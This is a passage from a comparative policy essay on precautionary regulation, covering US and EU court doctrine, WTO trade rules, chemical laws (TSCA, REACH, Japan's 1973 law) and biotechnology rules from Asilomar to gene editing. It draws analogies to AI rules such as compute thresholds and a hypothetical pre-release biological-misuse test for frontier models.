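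Ambitious rules face another obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. Stevens had similarly demanded a clear mandate in the benzene case.

### The precautionary principle in European law

American judges look to each statute to decide whether a regulator may take precautions, while in the European Union the permission comes from a general principle. The EU treaties require environmental policy to be "based on the precautionary principle" but do not define it. The Council, where national ministers meet, has stated that the principle also applies to human health. Under the European Commission's 2000 communication on using the principle, measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier decisions, and officials should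 weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as the science improves, and decide who must produce the missing evidence.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Denmark banned it, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from livestock to people and make related hospital drugs ineffective, though Danish doctors were not yet using those drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. A further Danish study in live rats did not change its view. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless withdrew EU approval for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, calling this an interim precaution.

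Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued the Council and lost. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the EU's Court of First Instance held that the Council did not have to prove that the risk was real or serious, since waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of precaution. But the Council could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". It needed independent experts to assess the science as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed. It could depart from its own committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. If the Council met these requirements, the court would intervene only against a manifest error.

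Segnana approves of this division of labour because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should accept. The weak point is the vague boundary between a hypothetical risk and an uncertain one. The Council cited three inconclusive studies linking the drug's use in animals to resistance in people, and it is unclear from the ruling whether one would have been enough.

European judges sometimes rule against precautionary measures. On the same day in 2018, the General Court upheld restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides and annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed their consequences, which its own 2000 communication required it to do. This is fairly similar to the EPA's mistake over asbestos, although the Commission had to examine costs and benefits only in general terms and did not have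 to consider every milder option.

Lawmakers can also be challenged for doing too little. In *Blaise* (2019), discussed in *Fact or Fiction*, the Court of Justice examined whether the EU's pesticide law was cautious enough and upheld it. American law has no general equivalent.

### Provisional measures in world trade law

A country may satisfy its own courts and still break its promises to trading partners. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, requires scientific evidence for measures that restrict trade. Article 5.7 makes an exception where the evidence is insufficient. A government relying on it must meet four conditions, all of which the WTO's appeal judges treated as mandatory in a 1999 dispute over Japanese fruit testing:

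- The scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The measure rests on the relevant information that is available.
- The government seeks the information it needs for a fuller assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

"Insufficient" has a narrow meaning here. In a 2003 case about Japanese restrictions on American apples, the appeal judges held that the exception applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk adequately, not merely when some uncertainty remains about a well-studied risk. The exception later became a central issue in the dispute over Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops.

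Trade law allows precaution mainly as a temporary measure. EU law also calls for precautionary measures to be reviewed, but the "interim" ban on virginiamycin never ended, and in 2006 the EU banned farmers from using any antibiotic to promote growth.

### A failed biological-weapons test in court

Suppose a government requires developers of frontier models to test, before release, whether a model helps people with no training in biology plan a biological weapon. One group works with the model and another with only a search engine. If the group with the model completes at least 10 percentage points more of the tasks, the model fails. The developer must then protect the model against theft, block dangerous answers and check the identity of users who ask about pathogens, and may not release the model until these safeguards are in place.

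One model fails, completing 45% of tasks against 20%. Nobody has used it in an attack, and biologists disagree about whether planning was ever the hard part of one. Officials guess that each year the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. The safeguards would cost $20 million a year and are assumed, for simplicity, to remove the whole risk.

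If Congress has written the test and the 10-point threshold into law, the agency needs to show only that the model failed. Courts generally require only a rational basis for economic legislation, so the benzene ruling's requirement of significant risk does not apply. The developer could still argue that the test was badly run, or that blocking answers violates free speech. *Loper Bright* would matter only if some term in the statute were unclear.

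If an American agency set the threshold, the result would depend largely on the statute's wording. If the agency may regulate models that "endanger" the public, the petrol case supports it. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be so severe that a low probability could be enough, and the agency could explain its choice of 10 points as a policy judgment. It would still have to link success at planning to the ability to build a weapon, because a failed test shows what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to misuse it.

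The agency would have a harder time under the wording from the benzene case. It would have to show only that a significant risk probably existed, not that an attack was more likely than not. But Stevens's examples concerned the risk to one person. Ten deaths a year among 340 million Americans give each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 425,000, hundreds of times smaller than his one in a thousand. The agency would reply that a small chance of mass death is a different kind of risk, and Stevens's examples do not settle whether that is right. If the agency lost, it could probably still require testing and reporting, which are similar to the monitoring that Stevens accepted.

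A "least burdensome" clause would also require the agency to explain why identity checks alone, or blocked answers alone, were not enough. The agency would have a stronger case than the EPA had with asbestos, because the developer could release the model once the safeguards were in place. At $2 million per expected life saved, the rule also looks affordable. But if the chance of an attack were one in a million, the cost would be $200 million per life, well above the figure for asbestos pipe. The test result cannot show which estimate of that chance is right, so the experts in court would argue mostly about the estimate.

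The agency would be in the weakest position if it relied on an old consumer-protection statute that doesn't mention AI. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would interpret the statute themselves, and under *West Virginia* they might require clearer authorization from Congress, so the rule would probably fail no matter how good the evidence was.

If the European Commission set the threshold, the developer would call the risk hypothetical because no attack had occurred. The Commission would have a good answer under *Pfizer*, because a measured difference between two groups is scientific evidence even if its meaning is disputed. It would also need an independent expert assessment, a reasoned reply to any expert advice it rejected, and some account of costs and benefits, and with those it would probably win. Its case would be weaker if it relied on training compute alone, without any testing. If the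 EU legislature set the threshold instead, judges would still ask whether the threshold was proportionate, but they would allow even more latitude.

**Trade law.** The SPS Agreement does not cover AI models, so Article 5.7 applies only by analogy. The rule would meet that standard at first, because the evidence is thin and the government has used what exists. It would become vulnerable to challenge if officials commissioned no further research and left the 10-point threshold unreviewed for a decade. A foreign developer's government would more likely bring a complaint under the WTO's agreement on services, which has exceptions for health and national security. Its best argument would be that the rule treated foreign models worse than domestic ones.

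### Doctrine as evidence of culture

The case law offers some support for Morag-Levine's theory that Continental legal traditions give officials more authority to act on suspicion. When the legislature has not settled how much evidence is enough, European judges start from a principle that favours precaution, while American judges look for permission from Congress. This difference matters for AI because most existing statutes predate frontier models.

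American judges do sometimes accept precaution, as they did in the petrol case. In the cotton dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a strict OSHA standard without requiring the agency to weigh costs against benefits. Stevens noted in the benzene case that Congress sometimes makes companies prove a substance safe. Wiener gives the approval of new drugs before sale as a long-standing American example. A clearly worded AI statute could reach step 4 or 5 without a change in judicial doctrine.

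The close votes are another reason for caution about explaining these rulings by national character, because a lasting culture is a poor explanation for a result that one judge could have changed. A single different vote in 1976 would have left the EPA unable to act on leaded petrol without firmer proof, and one in 1980 would have saved the benzene rule.

Court rulings also form a biased sample. Companies challenge only some rules, and agencies drop others because they expect to lose, as the EPA did with chemical bans after 1991. A strict doctrine may therefore have its greatest effect on rules that agencies never propose. Doctrine also cannot explain why legislators chose "endanger" in one statute and "least burdensome" in another. They may have thought about evidence the way their judges did, or the chemical industry may have lobbied more effectively.

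## Chemicals: duties set off by tonnage and duties that waited for proof

The "least burdensome" clause that undid the American asbestos ban came from the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which President Ford signed in October 1976. TSCA covers industrial chemicals such as solvents, dyes and flame retardants, and leaves drugs, pesticides and food additives to other laws. Thirty years later the European Union passed a law on much the same substances that required companies rather than officials to produce the evidence. Comparing the two laws shows how waiting for proof and acting on a trigger have worked over decades.

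### The American law of 1976

TSCA treated a chemical differently depending on whether companies were already selling it. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and all of them could stay there without a safety assessment. To restrict one, the agency had to show an "unreasonable risk", which it interpreted as requiring an extensive comparison of costs and benefits. It then had to choose the least burdensome adequate remedy.

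Showing that a chemical poses a risk usually takes toxicity tests. The EPA could order companies to run them, but only by issuing a formal rule after making one of two findings. One was that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. This requirement was nearly circular, because officials who suspected that a solvent damaged the liver but had no liver studies lacked the evidence they needed to demand them. The other was that companies made a lot of the chemical and that much of it reached people or the environment. That finding did not depend on toxicity, but the agency had to establish it separately for each chemical.

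*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%. The EPA had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals, but that count overstates how well the law worked. Congress had ordered one of the five restrictions, on the industrial compounds known as PCBs, in TSCA itself, and the court had struck down most of another, on asbestos. The small number of tests is a more serious failing than the small number of restrictions. Few restrictions would be needed if nearly all the chemicals were harmless, but without tests nobody could tell whether they were.

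A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. It had to submit any safety data it already had, but it did not have to run new tests. If the agency did not act in that time, the company could start production.

This weak check still achieved more than the elaborate procedure for existing chemicals. GAO reported that the EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about 11%. For existing chemicals the share was 0.008%. The comparison somewhat favors the check on new chemicals, since many of those actions were mild and a chemical not yet on the market has no workers or customers to defend it, but both figures come from the same agency working under the same courts.

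In 1998 the EPA also invited companies to volunteer basic hazard data on chemicals made or imported at more than a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year, and they offered data on more than 2,000. This voluntary tonnage trigger was at step 3 of the five-step scale, and it covered about ten times as many chemicals as two decades of compulsory testing had.

### Japan's response to a mass poisoning

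Japan began screening new chemicals before the United States did. In 1968 people in western Japan fell ill after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs, which had leaked from heating pipes at the factory. The stability that manufacturers valued in PCBs also lets them persist for decades in soil and body fat. In October 1973 Japan's parliament passed the Chemical Substances Control Law, probably the first national law to require industrial chemicals to be examined before manufacture.

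According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Outline of the Chemical Substances Control Law*, the examination covers whether a new substance resists breaking down, accumulates in living things, and may be toxic over long periods. PCBs have all three properties, and the law in effect looked for other chemicals like them. A chemical that harmed people but then broke down quickly could pass the original screen.

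Japan left its existing chemicals on the market too. CIRS's *The Chemical Substance Control Law after the Amendment*, an April 2011 chart of the system, puts their number at about 20,600. By then the law also used tonnage, so a new substance made or imported at no more than one tonne a year could receive a lighter confirmation instead of the full evaluation.

### No data, no market

Until 2007 the European system resembled the American one. It required notification of new chemicals but allowed some 100,000 substances already on the market before September 1981 to stay there. Officials listed 141 existing substances for priority assessment and worked through them slowly.

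The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), replaced that system. Under the heading "No data, no market", it forbids companies to make or import one tonne or more of a substance a year unless they register it. The rule applied to old substances as well as new ones, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, generally starting with the largest volumes.

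Registration mostly requires companies to produce information. How much information each company must produce depends on how much of the substance it makes or imports, according to a guide to the law from CNRS, France's national research centre.

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must supply |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties, plus basic toxicity data for new substances and for older ones that raise concern |
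| 10 to 100 | All of the above, short studies of repeated exposure, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | All of the above, and longer studies, including effects on unborn young |
| 1,000 or more | All of the above, and further studies of reproduction and long-term effects |

Before running the longer animal studies, the company must submit a testing proposal so that officials can prevent unnecessary experiments. At 10 tonnes, the law requires safeguards as well as disclosure, because the company must describe in its safety report how it will control any risks it finds and then apply those controls.

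A company can normally start making a new substance three weeks after submitting its registration file, without the European Chemicals Agency having approved the substance. The agency first checks only that the file is complete. It examines the science later, and only in some of the files.

The law is much stricter about "substances of very high concern". These include chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or impair reproduction, and those that persist and accumulate in the environment. Officials first put such a substance on a candidate list. If they move it to the authorisation list, they set a date after which nobody may use it without permission. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. By 2025 the candidate list had about 250 entries and the authorisation list had 59.

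A third procedure, restriction, resembles the American one. Officials can ban or limit a substance at any tonnage, but they have to show an unacceptable risk.

### Where tonnage resembles compute and where it doesn't

The recitals of REACH, in the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, say that volume gives an indication of how much of a substance may reach people and the environment. Tonnage is therefore a proxy for exposure, much as compute is for capability, and it has the same practical advantages. A company can calculate it in advance, an inspector can check it against purchase records, and small producers avoid the most expensive duties.

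Both proxies misclassify individual products. For example, a nearly harmless salt made at 5,000 tonnes a year would need the full set of studies, while a potent carcinogen sold in a consumer spray at 0.9 tonnes would need no registration. REACH deals with this by basing authorisation on a substance's properties, not its volume. Proposals to follow a compute threshold with capability tests would add a similar second check to AI rules.

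The comparison between tonnage and compute fails at an important point, because risk depends both on how dangerous something is and on how many people it reaches. Tonnage measures only reach, while compute measures only how dangerous a model might be. The number of users would be a closer AI equivalent of tonnage, but a regulator can count users only after release.

Tonnage thresholds also don't go out of date, as compute thresholds do when algorithms improve. A tonne of benzene is as toxic today as it was in 2006, and REACH has kept the same four thresholds since it took effect.

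Physical goods are also harder to copy than AI models. Using twice as much of a solvent means making twice as much, which may push the company into a higher tonnage band, but someone who obtains a model's files can run more copies without any new training. However, tonnage is easier to divide than a training run. REACH counts tonnage per company, so ten firms making 9 tonnes each can put 90 tonnes on the market without any of them owing a chemical safety report. Ten developers would find it harder to get the same model from ten small training runs.

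REACH has four tonnage bands, and AI rules could borrow this graduated structure. Crossing a threshold adds only some of the duties, so an error in placing any one threshold does less harm.

### The American reform of 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, signed in June 2016, rewrote the parts of TSCA that had caused the most trouble. The EPA could now order tests it needed for a review without first showing a risk. It had to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule and decide, without considering costs, whether each posed an unreasonable risk. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement.

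A company can no longer start making a new chemical simply because 90 days have passed. The EPA must either find that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk or restrict it. The agency must also impose restrictions if it has too little information to judge the risk.

In practice, the EPA restricts most new chemicals. Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist representing an industry coalition, complained about this to senators in March 2026 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). He said only substances with low hazard for both health and the environment escaped restriction, and he compared the agency's approach to requiring every ocean swimmer to use a shark cage whether or not a shark was nearby. By his account, Congress had rejected a test of "reasonable likelihood of no harm", but the agency had applied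 one under four administrations.

Senator Kevin Cramer added at the hearing that a new chip-making chemical could need up to 15 years of testing in the United States, while Europe and Asia approved such chemicals in under three months. These figures come from the semiconductor industry, and the difference with Europe partly reflects tonnage, since chipmakers use very small amounts of these chemicals and REACH doesn't require registration below one tonne. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse saw a different danger in former industry officials running the EPA's chemicals office.

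For existing chemicals, the reform produced restrictions and then lawsuits. The EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a paint stripper and solvent whose fumes have killed dozens of Americans, prohibited 40 of its 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13. It set a workplace limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 25. The Fifth Circuit threw out the rule on 15 September 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges held that the EPA had to find an unreasonable risk for each use, not for the chemical as a whole. They also found no substantial evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment.

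Nobody in that case disputed that methylene chloride can kill, but evidence was missing on how people were exposed in particular uses, which is often what officials know least about. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) describes the "substantial evidence" standard in TSCA as more demanding than the one in general administrative law.

Courts sometimes push the other way. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told the EPA to reconsider a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because it covered too little, as reported in Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026). The agency had neglected exposure through waste and sewage sludge. Together, the two rulings require a more complete record whether the agency favors stricter or looser rules.

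### Both laws in late 2026

In April 2026 the EPA was about to finish its third set of risk-evaluation rules since the reform, according to *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026). The new rules would abandon the whole-chemical approach and let the agency leave out of its evaluations any uses and exposures that it thinks are unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk.

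Congress was considering further changes, partly because the EPA's authority to charge companies fees was due to expire on 30 September. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would have the agency consider a foreseeable use only if it was "more likely than not" to occur. This test would exclude a use with a 40% chance, however dangerous. In mid-November Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) still listed legislation as only a prospect.

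Europe has also been easing the burden on companies, though in minor ways. On 19 November, EU ministers approved simpler rules for labelling chemicals and delayed the start of stricter ones from 2028 to 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). The package did not change REACH's tonnage bands.

### What the laws achieved

REACH has produced far more data than the original TSCA. By the last REACH deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, while TSCA had led to compulsory testing of fewer than 200 in its first three decades. The gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in these counts, partly because companies may fill parts of a registration by arguing from similar substances instead of running new tests. The European agency has also often found information missing when it looked closely at selected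 files, so the value of a duty to submit data depends on someone being able to check the submissions.

It is hard to tell how many substances REACH drove off the market, because pre-registration was free and many firms pre-registered substances they never intended to sell. Companies pre-registered about 143,000 substances, nearly seven times the number they eventually registered. They surely withdrew some because of the cost of testing, and some of those chemicals may have been harmless.

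The main drawback of the reform in the United States has been delay. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* found in 2023 that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for the first ten existing chemicals and usually finished fewer than a tenth of new-chemical reviews within 90 days. When old products are exempt from review, a company with a safer solvent has to wait while its competitor goes on selling the old one. Senator Cramer raised this problem on behalf of industry, but it should worry environmentalists too.

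These figures don't measure health. Cancers appear decades after exposure and have many causes, so no one can yet say how much disease either system prevented. The evidence supports the narrower claim that regulators get information much faster when the burden is on companies than when officials must prove a need for it.

### What explains each choice

| Law | Duty | Step as written | In practice |
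|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, 1976 | Restrictions on existing chemicals | 2 | Hardly used |
| TSCA, 1976 | Notice of new chemicals | 3 | Often little safety data, with some negotiated controls |
| Japan, 1973 | Examination of new chemicals | 5 | Originally aimed at substances like PCBs |
| REACH, 2006 | Registration | 3, with safeguards at step 4 from 10 tonnes | Limited checking of files |
| REACH, 2006 | Authorisation | 5 | A few dozen substances |
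| REACH, 2006 | Restriction | 2 | Officials must make the case |
| TSCA, 2016 | Restrictions on existing chemicals | 2 | Courts have set aside or returned some rules |
| TSCA, 2016 | Safety finding for new chemicals | 5 | Slow, and usually ends in restrictions |

All of these duties are binding. For new chemicals, American law now ranks higher on the scale than ordinary REACH registration, which counts against the view that American institutions cannot act before they have proof.

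The disaster best explains Japan's law. It happened shortly before the law was passed, and the chemical involved had the three properties that the examination looks for. A cautious national culture might also have favoured early screening, but it would not by itself lead officials to look for those three properties. Disaster cannot explain everything, though, because Congress was also alarmed about PCBs, yet it banned them by name and required only notice for new chemicals.

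The wording of the 1976 Act largely explains its poor results, and industry pressure seems to explain that wording better than a general American demand for proof. Chemical manufacturers had opposed stronger versions of the bill for years, and they had much to lose from a review of products already on sale. Congress did not demand proof of harm in every field, since in the same decade it let the EPA act on air pollutants that "endanger" health and required companies to register pesticides before selling them. The legal tradition may still have made the industry's arguments easier to accept.

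Industry also helped shape the 2016 reform, this time in favour of more regulation. The American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019) describes the council as one of the negotiators. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), business wanted a predictable and credible federal system. States had been writing their own rules, and the reform limited their power to do so. A 2014 chemical spill in West Virginia that cut off tap water to about 300,000 people added some urgency, but Congress was already working on a bill.

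Party politics matters too. The procedures for evaluating existing chemicals have changed with each change of president since 2016, though if Engler is right, the strict treatment of new chemicals has not.

REACH is the strongest evidence for the cultural explanation. Its opening article bases the law on the precautionary principle, and the EU adopted the law even though Germany, France and Britain had large chemical industries and their leaders had warned the European Commission in 2003 that the plan could damage those industries. A simple theory of industry interests would have predicted a much weaker law. Lobbying reduced the data required in the lowest tonnage band but did not preserve the exemption for old substances.

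Morag-Levine's theory does not explain why Europe acted when it did. Europe had the same legal traditions in the 1980s and 1990s, when it left 100,000 existing chemicals alone much as the United States did. The theory is consistent with this because it concerns the authority to act, not the use of that authority. Frustration with the earlier system and public distrust after the mad cow crisis are both plausible explanations for the timing.

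The sharpest contrast also occurs within countries. The United States, Japan and, before REACH, Europe all examined new chemicals before they reached the market but left thousands of older ones on sale. Because the difference exists within each country, national culture cannot explain it, but the interests of companies and workers who already depend on a product can.

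## Biotechnology: containment levels, product rules and process rules

In 1976, the year Congress passed TSCA, the United States also adopted a safety rule that worked in almost the opposite way. It covered recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert a gene from one organism into another, usually a bacterium. No such experiment was known to have hurt anyone, but laboratories still had to take precautions, with stricter ones for experiments that experts thought might be more dangerous.

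### From Asilomar to containment levels

At a 1973 conference, some of the scientists doing the research worried that foreign DNA might make a harmless bacterium infectious. In July 1974, a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether that pause should end.

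In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Moving DNA between bacteria that already swap genes in nature called for little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA, which might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, called for safety cabinets, negative air pressure and bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for toxins, too dangerous to do for the time being. They recommended that protection start out strict and change as knowledge improved.

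The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
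| P2 | Safety cabinets for some procedures |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports |

Biological containment had three levels, based on how poorly the bacteria would survive if they escaped. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. EK2 and EK3 meant weaker versions of K-12, such as ones that die in sunlight, and scientists had to submit survival data to prove that they were weaker. A laboratory could sometimes use stronger physical containment in place of stronger biological containment, or the reverse. For example, to clone random primate DNA, it needed either P3 with EK3 bacteria or P4 with EK2 bacteria.

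These duties belong at step 4 of the five-step scale, or at step 5 for experiments that needed NIH's advance approval. The type of experiment triggered them, as a proxy for a danger nobody could measure.

NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding funding. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants. Companies did not have to comply, but most did so voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to stopping the research until someone had assessed the risks. None of the bills reached the floor of either house.

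In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the problem. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

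The guidelines show that American institutions were willing to impose precautions before any harm had occurred. But they are a weak test of Morag-Levine's theory, which concerns officials' legal authority over private conduct, because NIH was mostly setting conditions for its own grants. Congress considered binding private companies but did not do so, as her theory would predict. The industry explanation predicts the same thing, however, and by then the evidence was becoming more reassuring.

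### How the rules loosened

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely or never became infected.

NIH proposed looser guidelines in September 1977 but did not issue them until December 1978, after two rounds of public comment. Its director, Fredrickson, spent much of that year on the revision.

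The 1978 version lowered most containment levels, exempted the least hazardous experiments and set out how anyone could propose further changes. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it relaxed the requirements for many experiments with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. That year David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, co-wrote a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

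Talbot notes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. This record is good evidence that the common experiments were safe, but weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, which few people performed and only under heavy containment. The guidelines are still in use, and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) requires researchers to report accidents such as needlesticks and spills.

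NIH could relax its rules quickly because they were not law and had a procedure for changing them. The scientists bound by the rules also had a strong voice in revising them, which helps when rules are too strict but risks weakening rules that are justified. Partly for that reason, the 1978 version of the rules added non-scientists to the national advisory committee and required each local committee to include at least two people from outside the institution.

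AI regulators should not expect evidence of safety to accumulate this steadily. K-12 was the same bacterium in 1981 as in 1976, so each reassuring experiment added to the last. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

### Products in America, process in Europe

The original guidelines forbade scientists to release modified organisms outdoors. In 1983 NIH made an exception for a field test of bacteria that might protect potato plants from frost, and opponents sued. A federal appeals court blocked the test in 1985 because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Judge Wright, who had written the leaded-petrol ruling, also wrote this one. The test took place in 1987.

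By then the White House had decided how to regulate commercial biotechnology. Its 1986 Coordinated Framework relied on existing laws and assigned each product to the agency that already handled similar ones. The EPA regulated pesticides, the Food and Drug Administration food and medicines, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) plants that might spread pests. The reasoning was that a product's risk depends on what it is and how people use it, not on the technique used to make it.

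American practice did not follow this principle consistently, because whether USDA's 1987 rule applied depended partly on the technique used. The rule covered an engineered plant if it contained DNA from a plant pest. Most engineered plants did, because developers usually inserted genes with a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours. A developer who shot the same gene into the plant on tiny metal particles could avoid the rule, even though the resulting crop might be nearly identical. For most foods from engineered plants, the Food and Drug Administration only asked companies to consult it voluntarily.

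In April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one for laboratories and one for releases, that made genetic modification itself the trigger for regulation. Anyone who wanted to plant or sell a modified organism first had to submit a risk assessment and get official consent. This requirement depended on how the organism was made rather than on its traits, so a conventionally bred tomato with an unusual trait was exempt.

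AI regulators face a similar choice. A compute threshold is a process trigger because it depends on how a developer made the model. Capability thresholds depend on what the model can do, which makes them product triggers. A process trigger applies early and can cover dangers that nobody thought to test for. A product trigger exempts harmless cases, but only if regulators know what to look for.

### The approval freeze

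The European procedure gave national governments many chances to object. If they could not agree on an application, it went to a committee and then to ministers, and it could stall for years without being formally rejected. The last approval under the old directive came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The result was in practice a temporary ban on new crops, although no law established it and the written rule remained at step 5 throughout. The freeze ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

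The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU in 2003. A WTO panel reported in 2006 that a general freeze on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 had caused "undue delay". It found such delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined individually. It also ruled against six EU countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved, because the bans did not rest on adequate risk assessments. The panel found that the exception for provisional measures did not apply, because the EU's own scientific committees had found enough evidence to assess the same crops.

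The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or equivalent to conventional ones. It did not rule on Europe's right to require approval before sale, which the complainants had not challenged, and it declined to say whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law. A government could therefore keep precautionary licensing, provided it decided applications without undue delay and based any ban on a proper assessment.

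The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. The EU approved many modified crops for import but hardly any for planting, and in 2015 it allowed national governments to ban cultivation without showing a risk to health or the environment. More than half soon did, for all or part of their territory.

### Gene editing strains the old triggers

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool described in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. Breeders had long produced random mutations by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, and EU law exempted those methods because of their long safety record. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer methods were not exempt. As in chemicals regulation, newer products faced a check that older ones did not, so a plant with a single deliberate edit needed full authorisation even though one with many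 random mutations didn't.

The ruling was also difficult to enforce. According to the recitals of the European Union's new regulation, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. A compute threshold has the same weakness, since an inspector can't determine a model's training compute from its answers and needs records from the developer or the chip supplier.

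The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. These plants must stay below limits on the size and number of their genetic changes, and the limit on the total is higher for species with more copies of their genome. Officials check these criteria before release, but the developer does not have to prove the plant safe. Once a plant qualifies, the law on genetically modified organisms no longer applies to it. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need authorisation, as do plants with genes from species they could not cross with. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), some safeguards remain for category 1: seed bags must carry a label, organic farmers may not use the seeds, and emergency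 powers apply if a plant turns out to pose a serious risk.

The Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes this as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics rather than by how developers made them. The shift is incomplete because, at Parliament's request, edited plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, even if a conventional breeder could produce the same plant. According to the recitals, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". This is a sensible reason to regulate the trait, but it does little to justify a rule that applies only to edited plants.

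England moved earlier with its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023, which created a lighter procedure for edited plants and animals whose changes could have come from traditional breeding. The regulations for plants took effect on 13 November 2025. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) calls England's treatment of plants similar to the EU's category 1. The EU has no equivalent for animals. Precision-bred crops may be sold in Scotland and Wales, but farmers there may not grow them.

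In June 2026 the High Court found the English regulations unlawful in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (2026). Ministers had believed the Act did not let them require labels, but the judge held that it did, as Farmers Weekly's *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules* explains. He did not rule that edited food was dangerous. As of July, the court had not yet decided what changes the regulations needed, according to The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful*.

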